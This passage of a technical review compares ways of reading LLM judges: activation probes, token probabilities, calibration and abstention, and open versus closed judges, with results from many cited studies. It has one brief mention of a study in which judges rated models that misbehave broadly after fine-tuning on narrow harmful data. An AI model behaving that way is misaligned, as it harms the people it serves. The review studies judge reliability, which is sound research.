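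Even the MT-Bench gain may come partly from the probe learning patterns specific to that benchmark. MT-Bench contains answers from only six models, so a probe that recognises the strongest model's style can predict many votes. The full-activation probe's accuracy of 0.756 is also higher than the 0.646 agreement between two people that Mukherjee and Sitaram report for this dataset, though they point out that agreement between people does not limit accuracy against a fixed set of labels.

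### Did the probes learn quality or length?

Token probabilities fail most clearly on the adversarial part of LLMBar. The judges picked the right answer 45.6% of the time, averaged over both orders, which is worse than guessing, while the full-activation probe reached 84.6%. In this part, the answer with more surface appeal is usually wrong, and always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79.9% of the time.

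A probe can learn that rule from the labels, but the judge's verdict doesn't use them. The length-only classifier, which doesn't need a judge, beats the layer read-out probe on both LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On RewardBench 2 it also beats the full-activation probe, by 96% to 91%. A developer with labels from either benchmark could get most of the probe's improvement by counting words.

Mukherjee and Sitaram reply that the length-only classifier needs labels from the benchmark it scores, and that its accuracy falls close to chance where length is uninformative, as on JudgeBench (0.52). But both points largely apply to their probes too, which also learned from each benchmark's own labels and reached only 0.54 and 0.55 on JudgeBench.

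Their other reply is stronger. They used a regression to remove whatever nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, could predict about the activations, then trained the probe on the remainder. On LLMBar, accuracy fell from 0.846 with the full activations to 0.686, while a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.507. The probe therefore kept a little over half of its advantage over guessing. On a subset in which length did not favour either answer, the probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict scored 0.482.

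Length alone cannot explain these results, but other surface cues might. The nine features do not include tone, so a probe that learned to give low scores to LLMBar's wrong answers because of their polished tone would pass both controls. The regression may also leave some information about length in the activations if the two are not linearly related.

A fairer baseline would use the same labels with the judge's final probabilities. When a verdict is right 45.6% of the time, reversing it is right 54.4% of the time, and a few labels are enough to discover this. The appendix of *Opening LLM Judges* reports a similar baseline. On LLMBar, a reader limited to the final layer reached 0.582, and one that used all the layers reached 0.738. A figure caption leaves some doubt about whether the 0.582 is for the final layer or the middle ones. If it is for the final layer, the earlier layers add about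 16 points beyond what the labels and final probabilities would provide.

### Transfer to new judges and new texts

A probe would be more useful if it worked without fresh labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained one on the layer read-outs of 49 judges and applied it to the fiftieth, without using any labels for that judge. The change in accuracy compared with the new judge's own verdict was:

| Benchmark | Change, in percentage points |
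|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | +7.7 |
| JudgeBench | −0.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | −3.1 |

Adding length as an input raised the LLMBar gain to 32 points, but Mukherjee and Sitaram exclude that figure from their claims because length nearly determines the right answer on that benchmark.

Transfer between benchmarks was worse. A probe trained on LLMBar and tested on RewardBench 2 scored 29 points below the verdict. Since the verdict scored between 62% and 68%, the probe must have been right less than 40% of the time. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so this one had probably learned a rule that tends to pick the wrong answer on the new texts. Probes trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth beat the verdict in only one of the eight cases. Pooling the datasets in training produced a gain of 3 points.

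These results differ sharply from those of Maiya and colleagues, whose unsupervised probes transferred well. Training on human labels may explain the difference, because it lets a probe rely on any cue that predicts the right answer in the training data. The two studies also used different texts, activations and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend fitting a length-only classifier before deciding whether to train a probe. Across the eight benchmarks, the probe's gain over the verdict rose with this classifier's accuracy (Spearman correlation 0.90). Their rule of thumb is to use a probe when length alone predicts at least 75% of the labels. Only three benchmarks meet that condition, and the threshold comes from the same eight benchmarks, so it needs testing on others. The threshold also selects the cases where a simple correction for length would help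 most.

### Why single answers gave conflicting results

If probes mainly correct for cues that distinguish two answers, they should help less when a judge sees one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this with two sets of Indian-language answers that people had rated against a rubric. These are the average Spearman correlations with the human ratings:

| Dataset | Judges | Written score | Best single layer | Probe |
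|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | 50 | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
| Pariksha | 44 | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.053 |

As predicted, the probe brought no gain, but the written scores did not agree with people either. Because every method failed, the test cannot show whether activations contain more information than the output. Each dataset also had only 80 ratings, which is very few for training a probe and means that one judge's correlation has a standard error of about 0.11. In the earlier Indian-language study, judges' correlation with a single rater reached 0.42 on one quality, so correlations near zero are not inevitable for such texts.

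LAGER also scores one answer at a time, and it did find a gain. Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that the results are compatible because reading the activations helps whenever the error enters at the output stage, where the judge turns its internal state into a verdict. Such errors can come from misleading surface features or from badly calibrated score probabilities, and LAGER may correct the latter. They also list differences between the studies, including whether the judge compares two answers or scores one, and whether the method requires training.

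Some of these differences do not explain the conflict, because the failed test used single answers, as LAGER's tests did, and the best version of LAGER has trained weights. A simpler explanation is that Lai and colleagues used judges whose scores already correlated with human ratings, so there was a signal to improve. They also had about 2,000 ratings in each of two datasets. Running LAGER on Samiksha and the probe on FLASK would show whether the method or the data caused the different results.

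### Is a probe better than fixing the judge?

A developer with weight access and labels can also fine-tune the judge. Two experiments by Mukherjee and Sitaram gave the probe and the fine-tuned judge the same labels, with opposite results:

| Experiment | Original judge | Probe | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 judges, 3 benchmarks, 256 labels, LoRA | 0.550 | 0.634 | 0.724 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 4 benchmarks, 3,349 labels, all weights | 0.700 | 0.753 | 0.659 |

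LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. It beat the probe by 9 points on average, and by 88% to 77% on LLMBar. Fine-tuning all the weights made the judge less accurate overall, mainly because its accuracy on the safety pairs fell from 72% to 57%. The training used default settings, and Mukherjee and Sitaram do not claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning in general.

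Maiya and colleagues found that supervised probes did better than both kinds of fine-tuning for three Gemma 2 judges, with 5,000 training examples each. They fine-tuned the judges for a single pass over the data, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. Together, the two studies show that a probe can compete with fine-tuning, but they don't establish which is better for a given judge. The probe takes much less compute to train and much less space to store, with 41 parameters compared with 23.6 billion for Mistral-Small, and it leaves the judge unchanged.

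Some ways to improve a judge need neither labels nor access to its weights. In another test, on six judges and four benchmarks, the single verdict was right 56.8% of the time. Averaging over both answer orders raised this to 60.0%, and telling the judge to ignore length and position raised it to 61.7%. The probe reached 68.2%, but its whole advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On Chatbot Arena and JudgeBench, it did 1 to 5 points worse than the alternatives. A developer comparing ordinary chatbot answers would have done better with the changed prompt, which needs only text access.

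### What a successful probe shows about the judge

Even if a probe can predict people's preferences from a judge's activations, the judge may not have used that information to reach its verdict. Activations contain a lot of information about a text, probably enough for a probe to predict how many commas an answer has, even if the comma count didn't affect the judge's score. A supervised probe can combine such information in ways the judge never does, so it is partly a new judge built from the old one's activations.

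Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a preference can be decoded from a judge's activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the decoded preference. They present evidence for only the first two. To test the second, they ran each judge on the same pair in both orders and copied activations from one run into the other. The verdict began to change when they copied from a layer about 58% of the way through the model. The logit lens, which applies the judge's output matrix to a layer's activations, did not recover the final verdict until about 91%. Middle layers therefore influence the verdict before it can be decoded with the output matrix.

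A probe may rely on activations that the judge does not use to reach its verdict. Maiya and colleagues tested this by removing the probe's direction from the activations at every layer while the judge compared MT-Bench answers. If the judge had depended on that direction, its verdicts should have become less accurate, but F1 scores for five judges changed by between −0.01 and +0.03. They conclude that the judges probably did not use the features found by the probes. They suggest that several other directions may carry the same information, or that the probe may detect how a model assesses a choice already in the prompt, which could differ from how it makes the choice.

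The causal evidence is stronger for biases. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction associated with length in each judge's activations and removed it. The measured length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with the labels did not improve. Removing the bias was evidently not enough for a judge's ratings to reflect whatever better information its activations contained.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied cues that bias judge models, such as a note that most reviewers liked an answer. Shifting a judge's activations along the direction linked to a cue reproduced the biased scores on answers without the cue, and the opposite shift restored normal scores on answers with it. Random shifts of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. Xu and colleagues claim only that the shift can change the score, not that the judge normally becomes biased in this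 way.

Whether the judge used the information that a probe finds may not matter to someone who only wants better scores on familiar texts, but it matters more when the texts change. A probe that relies on a cue which happens to accompany good answers will fail on texts where it no longer does, as the LLMBar probe did on RewardBench 2. A developer therefore needs to test a probe on some labelled examples of new texts before using it on them.

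## Do the probabilities show when a judge is likely to be wrong?

Token probabilities often show when a judge is likely to be wrong, but not dependably. In tests on mathematics problems, they flagged wrong answers far better than the judge's written verdicts did. On most preference benchmarks, a judge is right more often when it assigns one verdict a high probability. This pattern fails when a response's length or polish misleads the judge, which can then assign its highest probabilities to wrong verdicts. The spread of a judge's probabilities is also a poor guide to how much people disagree.

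### Ranking texts and finding mistakes

Besides ranking texts, as in the earlier sections, a developer can use probabilities to decide which judgments to distrust. If a judge prefers text A with a probability of 0.95 in one comparison and 0.55 in another, A wins both times, but the developer has more reason to check the second verdict.

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the verdicts to which it gives a probability of 0.8, 80% should agree with the human label. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

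$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert a_m - c_m \rvert$$

Group $m$ contains $n_m$ verdicts, with accuracy $a_m$ and average confidence $c_m$. In this invented example, a judge gives 200 verdicts at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 80 | 52 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. A developer with labels can bring it to zero by replacing every 0.95 with 0.75, but this doesn't help find the mistakes. Checking the 80 verdicts with lower confidence finds 28 of the 58 mistakes both before and after the change, while checking 80 at random would find about 23.

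Finding mistakes depends on a different property, which researchers measure with the AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5. The judge in the example scores 0.56, and recalibration doesn't change that score.

The most accurate set-up is not always the best calibrated. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o reason and then choose between two MT-Bench answers, its accuracy was 87.3% and its squared error was 0.136. When it skipped the reasoning and picked from five grades of preference, its accuracy dropped to 85.8%, but its squared error also fell, to 0.087. The second set-up is better for someone who needs to know how far to trust each verdict.

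### From the confusion matrix to probes

*Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wagner, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method that tests whether arguments for other scores can change a judge's score. The judge first writes an argument for every possible score. The user then reads the probability of each score after each argument. On a 5-point scale, this gives a table of 25 probabilities, which Wagner and colleagues call a confusion matrix. If a 4 stays probable even after the argument for a 2, the judge is fairly certain of the 4. The method labels a judgment "low uncertainty" if exactly one score has an average probability above a threshold and the judge originally chose that score.

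Across three open-weight judges and five datasets, judgments with this label matched the reference ratings more often than the judge's ratings did overall. That comparison doesn't show whether the method works better than reading the probability of the original score. The method also takes 30 calls on a 5-point scale, 5 for the arguments and 25 for the probabilities. Where each score is a single token, one call per argument could return all five probabilities and cut the total to ten. The method needs log-probabilities, even though the paper's title calls it "black-box".

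Later, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes on judges' activations to predict whether a verdict was right. The judges reasoned before each verdict and expressed their uncertainty in words. The training data, PPE, contained both human preferences between chatbot answers and pairs of answers in which only one was correct. The table shows the ECE, averaged over six judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The training data included no examples from the other two benchmarks.

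| Source of the confidence | PPE, human preferences | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's stated confidence | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Share of ten samples with the majority verdict | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Probe | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The probe's confidence was the best calibrated on human preferences and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with one correct answer, but the worst calibrated on RewardBench, which is easier. Radharapu and colleagues point out that an overconfident judge looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right. A judge whose confidence is always 95% has no calibration error on a benchmark where it is right 95% of the time, and an error of 0.35 where it is right 60% of the time. A good calibration figure therefore applies only to texts of similar difficulty.

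Better calibration did little to help find mistakes. On JudgeBench, the average AUROC over seven judges was 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.62 for the probe. The probe roughly halved the calibration error there, so most of its benefit probably came from lowering confidence overall, as in the invented example. A developer with the same labels could lower the stated confidence without access to activations.

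Token probabilities did worse, with AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.64 and an average of 0.53, hardly better than guessing. These results apply to judges that reason before giving a verdict, whose verdict probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1. It is unclear whether the probabilities came from the verdict token alone or from the whole reply, most of which is reasoning.

### Wrong answers on a small review budget

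A developer who can check only one answer in twenty needs the mistakes to have the lowest scores. Gulati and Wunder tested this with the three models' yes-or-no judgments of their own solutions to two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They sorted the solutions by the probability of "yes" and counted the wrong ones in the lowest 5%, then did the same with the probe's score.

This study used the correct answer to each problem as its standard, not a human rating. Sorting from the lowest probability of "yes" to the highest also puts confident "no" verdicts first, even though they may well be right. The test therefore shows how well the score finds wrong solutions, which is not quite the same as finding wrong judgments. When the judge approves a wrong solution, both the solution and the judgment are wrong.

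Reading the probability was a large improvement on the written verdict. Averaged over the six pairings of model and dataset, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect solutions was 0.59 for the written yes or no, 0.80 for the probability of "yes" and 0.87 for the probe. At 5% review, the results were:

| Model and dataset | Solutions that were wrong | Errors found, probability | Errors found, probe | Reviewed solutions that were wrong, probability | Reviewed solutions that were wrong, probe |
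|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 26% | 49% | 32% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 31% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 12% | 23% | 43% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 20% | 25% | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 16% | 17% | 85% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 8% | 10% | 79% | 100% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. The probe found more errors in every row, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. These gains are misleading on their own because they depend on how many errors there are to find. When half of all solutions are wrong, reviewing 5% of the solutions can uncover at most about 10% of the errors. Llama's probe reached that limit on MATH, so its gain of 2 points was the largest possible.

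The judge's own probabilities were still useful. In a random sample of Gemma's GSM8K solutions, 6% would be wrong, compared with 32% in the sample chosen by the probability of "yes". The probe's advantage also shrank as more solutions were reviewed. With 10% reviewed, it was clear in only four of the six cases, and with 20% reviewed, it had disappeared for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K.

Gulati and Wunder also used the scores to choose which problems to solve again. The model produced five new solutions to each of the lowest-scoring 10% of GSM8K problems and took the most common answer. For Llama, choosing problems by the probe's score instead of the probability of "yes" raised final accuracy by 1.2 points. For Gemma, it made no difference. Even when a low score correctly marks an answer as wrong, another attempt may not fix it.

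The probe's gains depended on training it with labelled solutions from the dataset it was tested on. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.27 lower than a probe trained on the target dataset. In five of the six transfers, it did worse than the probability of "yes", which needs no training. On MATH, for example, Llama's probe scored 0.87 after training on MATH and 0.60 after training on GSM8K, compared with 0.70 for the probability.

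The cause is uncertain, because the numerical precision of the weights and the maximum length of a solution changed along with the dataset. But a developer would often face several changes at once, so the probability of "yes" is the safer choice until there are labels for the new task. With labels, a simpler option than the probe is to train a classifier on the probability of "yes" and simple features such as length. The study did not test this, and Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that comparing the probe with such a classifier, trained on the same labels, would be fairer.

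### When a biased judge is confidently wrong

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested something closer to the everyday use of judges: whether 50 open-weight judges did better when they could abstain. They ranked each judge's verdicts by the margin between the probabilities of the two options, and did the same with the confidence of a probe on the layer read-outs. Their summary figure appears to be the accuracy on the most confident verdicts, averaged over every possible number of verdicts to keep. On that reading, an uninformative ranking scores the same as accuracy on all pairs, which makes it possible to calculate how much each kind of confidence helped:

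| Benchmark | Gain from the verdict margin, in points | Gain from the probe's confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | +8.3 | +8.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +6.9 | +7.5 |
| RewardBench, easy | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | +6.0 | +8.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | +5.1 | +4.8 |
| HH-RLHF | +4.0 | +2.9 |
| JudgeBench | +2.2 | +1.5 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | −2.5 | +6.4 |

Each gain is relative to the method's own accuracy, which for the verdict margin is the accuracy of the order-averaged verdict. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the margin was informative, and it identified the judge's mistakes about as well as the probe's confidence identified the probe's own mistakes. On MT-Bench, a perfect ranking would have gained about 25 points, so both methods achieved a third of the possible gain.

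On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the summary figure for the verdict margin was 0.431, which is worse than guessing and worse than the 0.456 that the same verdicts achieve without selection. Keeping only the confident verdicts made the judges less accurate. The probe's figure was 0.822. Mukherjee and Sitaram present the difference of 0.39 as an advantage for abstention, but about 0.30 of it comes from the probe's higher accuracy on all pairs, which may be partly due to length and other surface cues.

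A judge's probabilities reflect everything that influences its verdict, including its biases. Suppose the evidence about quality gives the better answer log-odds of 0.5, and the surface appeal of the worse answer pulls the judge the other way:

| Pull of surface appeal | Log-odds for the better answer | Judge's choice | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Better answer | 57% |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | Worse answer | 62% |
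| 2.5 | −2.0 | Worse answer | 88% |

The judge is most confident where the bias is strongest, so a developer who checks the least confident verdict first would check the only correct one. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, nearly every worse answer has some surface appeal, so this pattern can dominate the benchmark. In ordinary data, longer and more polished answers are often better, and in those cases the same bias makes the judge confident in the correct verdict.

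Running both orders exposes position bias, which favours a different answer when the order changes, but not length bias, which favours the same answer in both. Averaging over the orders even lowered the judges' accuracy on LLMBar because, as Mukherjee and Sitaram explain, position bias had been partly hiding the length bias. Drawing more samples doesn't help either, since every sample comes from the same biased distribution.

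They also looked for a confidence threshold above which the probe would be right at least 90% of the time, so that people would only need to judge the remaining pairs. At that standard, the probe could decide every pair on RewardBench 2, 88% of pairs on the easy part of RewardBench, and none on the difficult, subjective benchmarks.

### Does a judge's spread match people's disagreement?

On subjective questions, a judge can disagree with some people without being wrong. If 60% of people prefer text A, a perfectly calibrated judge gives A a probability of 0.6, and choosing A still disagrees with the other 40%. But a judge may also give A a probability of 0.6 because it can't tell which text is better, even though people all agree. Asking another person settles only the second case, and the probability alone doesn't show which case applies.

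Wang and colleagues tested whether judges are less certain when people disagree. They took 961 MT-Bench comparisons with more than one human vote and correlated the spread of the votes with the spread of the judge's probabilities. For GPT-4o, the Spearman correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was between 0.14 and 0.24 when the judge gave scores, and close to zero when it chose between the texts. The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ranks.

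They repeated the test on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, which several people had rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The correlation between GPT-4o's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness, but practically zero for complexity and verbosity.

Another limitation is that GPT-4o's distributions on a 9-point scale almost always had a single peak. On average, adding about 1% to the total probability was enough to remove any second peak. If half of the raters love an answer and half dislike it, the matching distribution has two peaks.

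A judge's probabilities can still match the distribution of human ratings more closely than a single score does. Wang and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, GPT-4o's full distribution was 0.75 points from the human one on the 0-to-4 scale, compared with 0.87 for its most probable score and 0.88 for its expected score. The full distribution was also the closest on the other four qualities, and for Llama on all five. On MT-Bench the improvement was small, and the expected score was usually closer under a version of the distance that penalises large gaps more heavily.

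Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, found a much larger mismatch with a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$ and $q_i$ is the judge's probability for it, then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum is zero when the judge's probabilities match the distribution of human ratings exactly, and it grows without limit as the judge's probability for an option that people chose approaches zero. If one rater in five chooses 3 and the judge gives 3 a probability of 0.0001, that option alone adds 1.5 to the sum.

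Chen and colleagues report that the divergence was typically above 2.0 before training. It was above 2.0 in 9 of 16 combinations of judge and dataset, including all four judges on SummEval and three of the four on MT-Bench. The table compares the results on these two datasets with a baseline judge that gives every option the same probability. The baseline's divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of options.

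| Judge | Training | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | None | at most 1.61 | at most 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | None | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 5.23 | 5.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 4.94 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Most common human label | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full human distribution | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 3.60 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Most common human label | 0.59 | 0.82 |
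| Llama-3.1-8B | Full human distribution | 0.51 | 0.72 |

By this measure, every untrained judge matched people worse than equal probabilities would have. The main reason is overconfidence, although the method may exaggerate it. Chen and colleagues read only the five most probable tokens, and when a score is missing from those five, the tiny probability the code assigns it can greatly affect the result. The human distributions are also rough. Some MT-Bench comparisons have a single vote, which looks like perfect agreement, and the SummEval ratings combine experts and crowd workers, whose average scores were almost uncorrelated.

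Ordinary fine-tuning on the most common label achieved about 90% or more of the reduction in divergence on these two datasets. This makes sense because the usual training objective heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so a judge that can't predict the label learns to spread its probability across the labels. Training on the full distribution reduced the divergence further but raised accuracy on the most common label by at most 2.2 percentage points.

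A judge could reach a fairly low average divergence just by learning how divided people usually are and giving every text a similar spread. Repeating Wang and colleagues' correlation test on the trained judges would show whether they had also learned which texts people disagree about more.

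## Is an open-weight judge with probabilities better than a stronger closed judge without them?

An open-weight judge with probabilities is not generally better than a stronger closed judge without them. In experiments with older models, token probabilities let a small open-weight judge perform as well as GPT-4o did with written scores when both rated chatbot answers one at a time. GPT-4o did clearly better when it compared two answers directly, which requires no probabilities. Larger open-weight judges have since matched closed ones on some tasks with written scores alone, so probabilities sometimes have only a small gap to close. The choice also depends on cost, privacy and whether others can reproduce the scores.

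### Separating the model from the score

Comparing an open judge's expected score with a closed judge's written score mixes the effect of the model with that of the probabilities. Testing both models with both kinds of score separates the two. Let $O_W$ and $O_E$ be the open judge's agreement with people when it uses its written and expected scores, and let $C_W$ be the closed judge's agreement with its written score. Then

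$$O_E - C_W = (O_E - O_W) - (C_W - O_W)$$

The first bracket is the open judge's gain from using its probabilities. The second is the closed judge's advantage when both judges write their scores. The open judge is better only if its gain is larger than that advantage. The formula does not use the fourth result, the closed judge's expected score, so it also works for closed models whose probabilities are unavailable.

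The four results below come from Liu et al. and Wang et al. The SummEval figures are Spearman correlations, and the others are accuracies for pointwise scoring without reasoning.

| Test | Weaker judge, written | Weaker judge, expected | Stronger judge, written | Stronger judge, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.346 | 0.401 | 0.502 | 0.514 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o | 71.9% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
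| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o | 72.2% | 79.3% | 84.0% | 88.0% |

Subtracting the results as in the formula gives:

| Test | Weaker judge's gain from probabilities | Stronger model's advantage | Weaker judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.055 | 0.156 | −0.101 |
| MT-Bench | 9.6 points | 8.6 points | +1.0 point |
| RewardBench | 7.1 points | 11.8 points | −4.7 points |

On SummEval, using the better model improved agreement with human ratings almost three times as much as using probabilities. GPT-4's written scores agreed with human ratings more than GPT-3.5's expected scores did on all four qualities, though the gap on fluency was small (0.438 to 0.424). GPT-3.5 was also a closed model, so this row compares a weaker judge with a stronger one and doesn't test open weights specifically. GPT-4's 0.514 came from 20 sampled answers, so a user with text-only access could have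 obtained it.

On MT-Bench, the two effects were about equal. Llama's 1-point lead is about 11 of the 1,132 pairs, which could easily be chance.

The stronger model's advantage depends on the task. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had average Spearman correlations with human ratings of 0.585 and 0.588 on Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies. On QAGS, which tests whether summaries are factually consistent with the article, GPT-3.5 did badly and GPT-4 did well. When two models are as close as they were on Topical-Chat, a small gain from probabilities could put the weaker one ahead.

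### Where probabilities could not close the gap

The parts of RewardBench show what Llama's probabilities could and could not do:

| Part of RewardBench | Llama, written | Llama, expected | GPT-4o, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 87.6% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| Chat Hard | 58.0% | 58.8% | 77.4% |
| Safety | 78.2% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| Reasoning | 64.8% | 81.9% | 80.3% |

With token probabilities, Llama overtook GPT-4o's written scores on ordinary chat and reasoning. But probabilities can't help when the judge favours the wrong answer for its surface appeal. On Chat Hard, which takes most of its pairs from LLMBar, they added less than 1 point, and Llama stayed almost 19 points behind GPT-4o.

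Pointwise scoring also puts the closed judge at a disadvantage. Showing GPT-4o both answers at once, in both orders, raised its accuracy considerably, and a developer can do this with text-only access. The next table shows each judge's best result across all the formats Wang and colleagues tried, with and without reasoning.

| Judge and access | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, written answers only | 86.5% | 89.7% |
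| Llama-3.1-8B, written answers or probabilities | 82.6% | 79.3% |
| Prometheus-2-7B, written answers or probabilities | 81.6% | 75.2% |

GPT-4o led Llama by about 4 points on human votes and by 10 on RewardBench. Comparing best results slightly favours the small judges, because they had twelve set-ups on each benchmark and GPT-4o had six. Llama's best result on MT-Bench also didn't use its probabilities, because it came from written scores given to both answers in one prompt.

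With ten answers, however, comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 prompts, while pointwise scoring takes 10. A small judge with probabilities is therefore most competitive when a developer has many answers to rank and can run only one prompt for each.

These results are from 2023 and 2024 models, and an 8-billion-parameter judge is a weak representative of open-weight models. Both effects may be much larger or smaller with current models.

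### Newer comparisons with human ratings

More recent studies mostly compare open and closed judges using the same kind of score, so they show how large the closed model's advantage is but can't show what probabilities add.

The broadest of them, *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), found hardly any advantage. It had 43 open and 11 closed judges score 1,994 answers to factual questions against a reference answer. Three experts had scored the same answers. The table shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged over the three experts.

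| Judge | Weights | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | Open | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 0.812 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 0.806 |
| One expert with another | n/a | 0.801 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 0.768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | 0.730 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.728 |
| GPT-5-chat | Closed | 0.720 |

All of these judges wrote their scores as text, without using token probabilities. GPT-4.5 was the only closed judge in the top six. Llama-3.1-8B matched GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had a higher Pearson correlation with the experts (0.818 to 0.800).

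Two features of the test may favour open judges. Llama and Mixtral models wrote the answers, and judges from those families may prefer their own style, though that can't explain Gemma's result. The judges also had a correct answer to compare with, so a stronger model had less need to use its own knowledge. The result may not apply when judges choose between two good answers without a reference.

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) compared six judges with expert labels on translations of plain-English requirements into logical formulas. An open judge, Llama-3.3-70B, also came first here, with a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.46 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for GPT-4.1. The newest closed models did worst because they were too strict about faithful paraphrases. A judge that is always too strict may still rank outputs well, and a developer could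 correct its threshold with a few labels. The low kappas are therefore weak evidence that these models can't tell good translations from bad ones.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is closer to a test of probability access, because every judge in it used an expected score. The judges rated responses from models that misbehave widely after fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data, and the researchers compared the verdicts with human labels. On the responses used for choosing a judge, kappa was 0.74 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.68 for GPT-4.1 and 0.63 for GPT-4o, with wide, overlapping confidence intervals. When the researchers weighted the responses to match the whole collection, kappa was slightly higher for GPT-4o (0.62) than for Llama (0.59).

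On fresh responses, the average kappa over eight kinds of misbehaviour was 0.59 for the open judge, Llama, and 0.60 for the closed judge, GPT-4.1 mini. Both judges ranked the eight tested models in the same order. The comparison leaves out the newest closed models because they return too few token probabilities or none.

Closed judges did better in two other studies. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents that operate computers, found that the leading open judges scored slightly lower than the best closed ones. A specially trained open judge with 9 billion parameters scored higher than every other open judge and about the same as the average closed one.

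Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges' ratings of health advice in three Indian languages with human ratings. The group that appears to contain the four closed frontier judges had an average Pearson correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for the three groups of open judges. These correlations are all too low for a judge to replace human raters. Sarvam-M, an open model with 24 billion parameters, reached 0.18 after training and with human-rated examples in its prompt, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.5. The comparison favors Sarvam-M because GPT-5.5 had no such examples, which a user with text-only access could have added to its prompt.

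None of these studies reports both an open judge's written and expected scores alongside a current closed judge's written score. Where the two judges' written scores perform equally well, as in *Judge's Verdict*, a gain of 2 or 3 points from probabilities could put the open judge ahead. That gain would be too small on hard tasks where the closed judge leads by 10 points or more.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

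Most estimates put open-weight models a few months behind closed ones in general capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of model capability; its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, gives a recent range of 2 to 3.5 months, down from nearly 10 months around the end of 2024.

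*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag behind closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. This may be because developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests. A company's own rubric and texts are more like a private benchmark, so the longer estimate may be the better guide for someone choosing a judge.

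An open model that lags in general capability isn't necessarily a worse judge. In Han and colleagues' test, Llama-3-70B had a kappa of 0.811, well above that of GPT-5-chat, which came out more than a year later. But the leading open models may gain less from their probabilities than Llama-3.1-8B did, because many of them reason before they answer, and reasoning usually narrows the distribution of scores.

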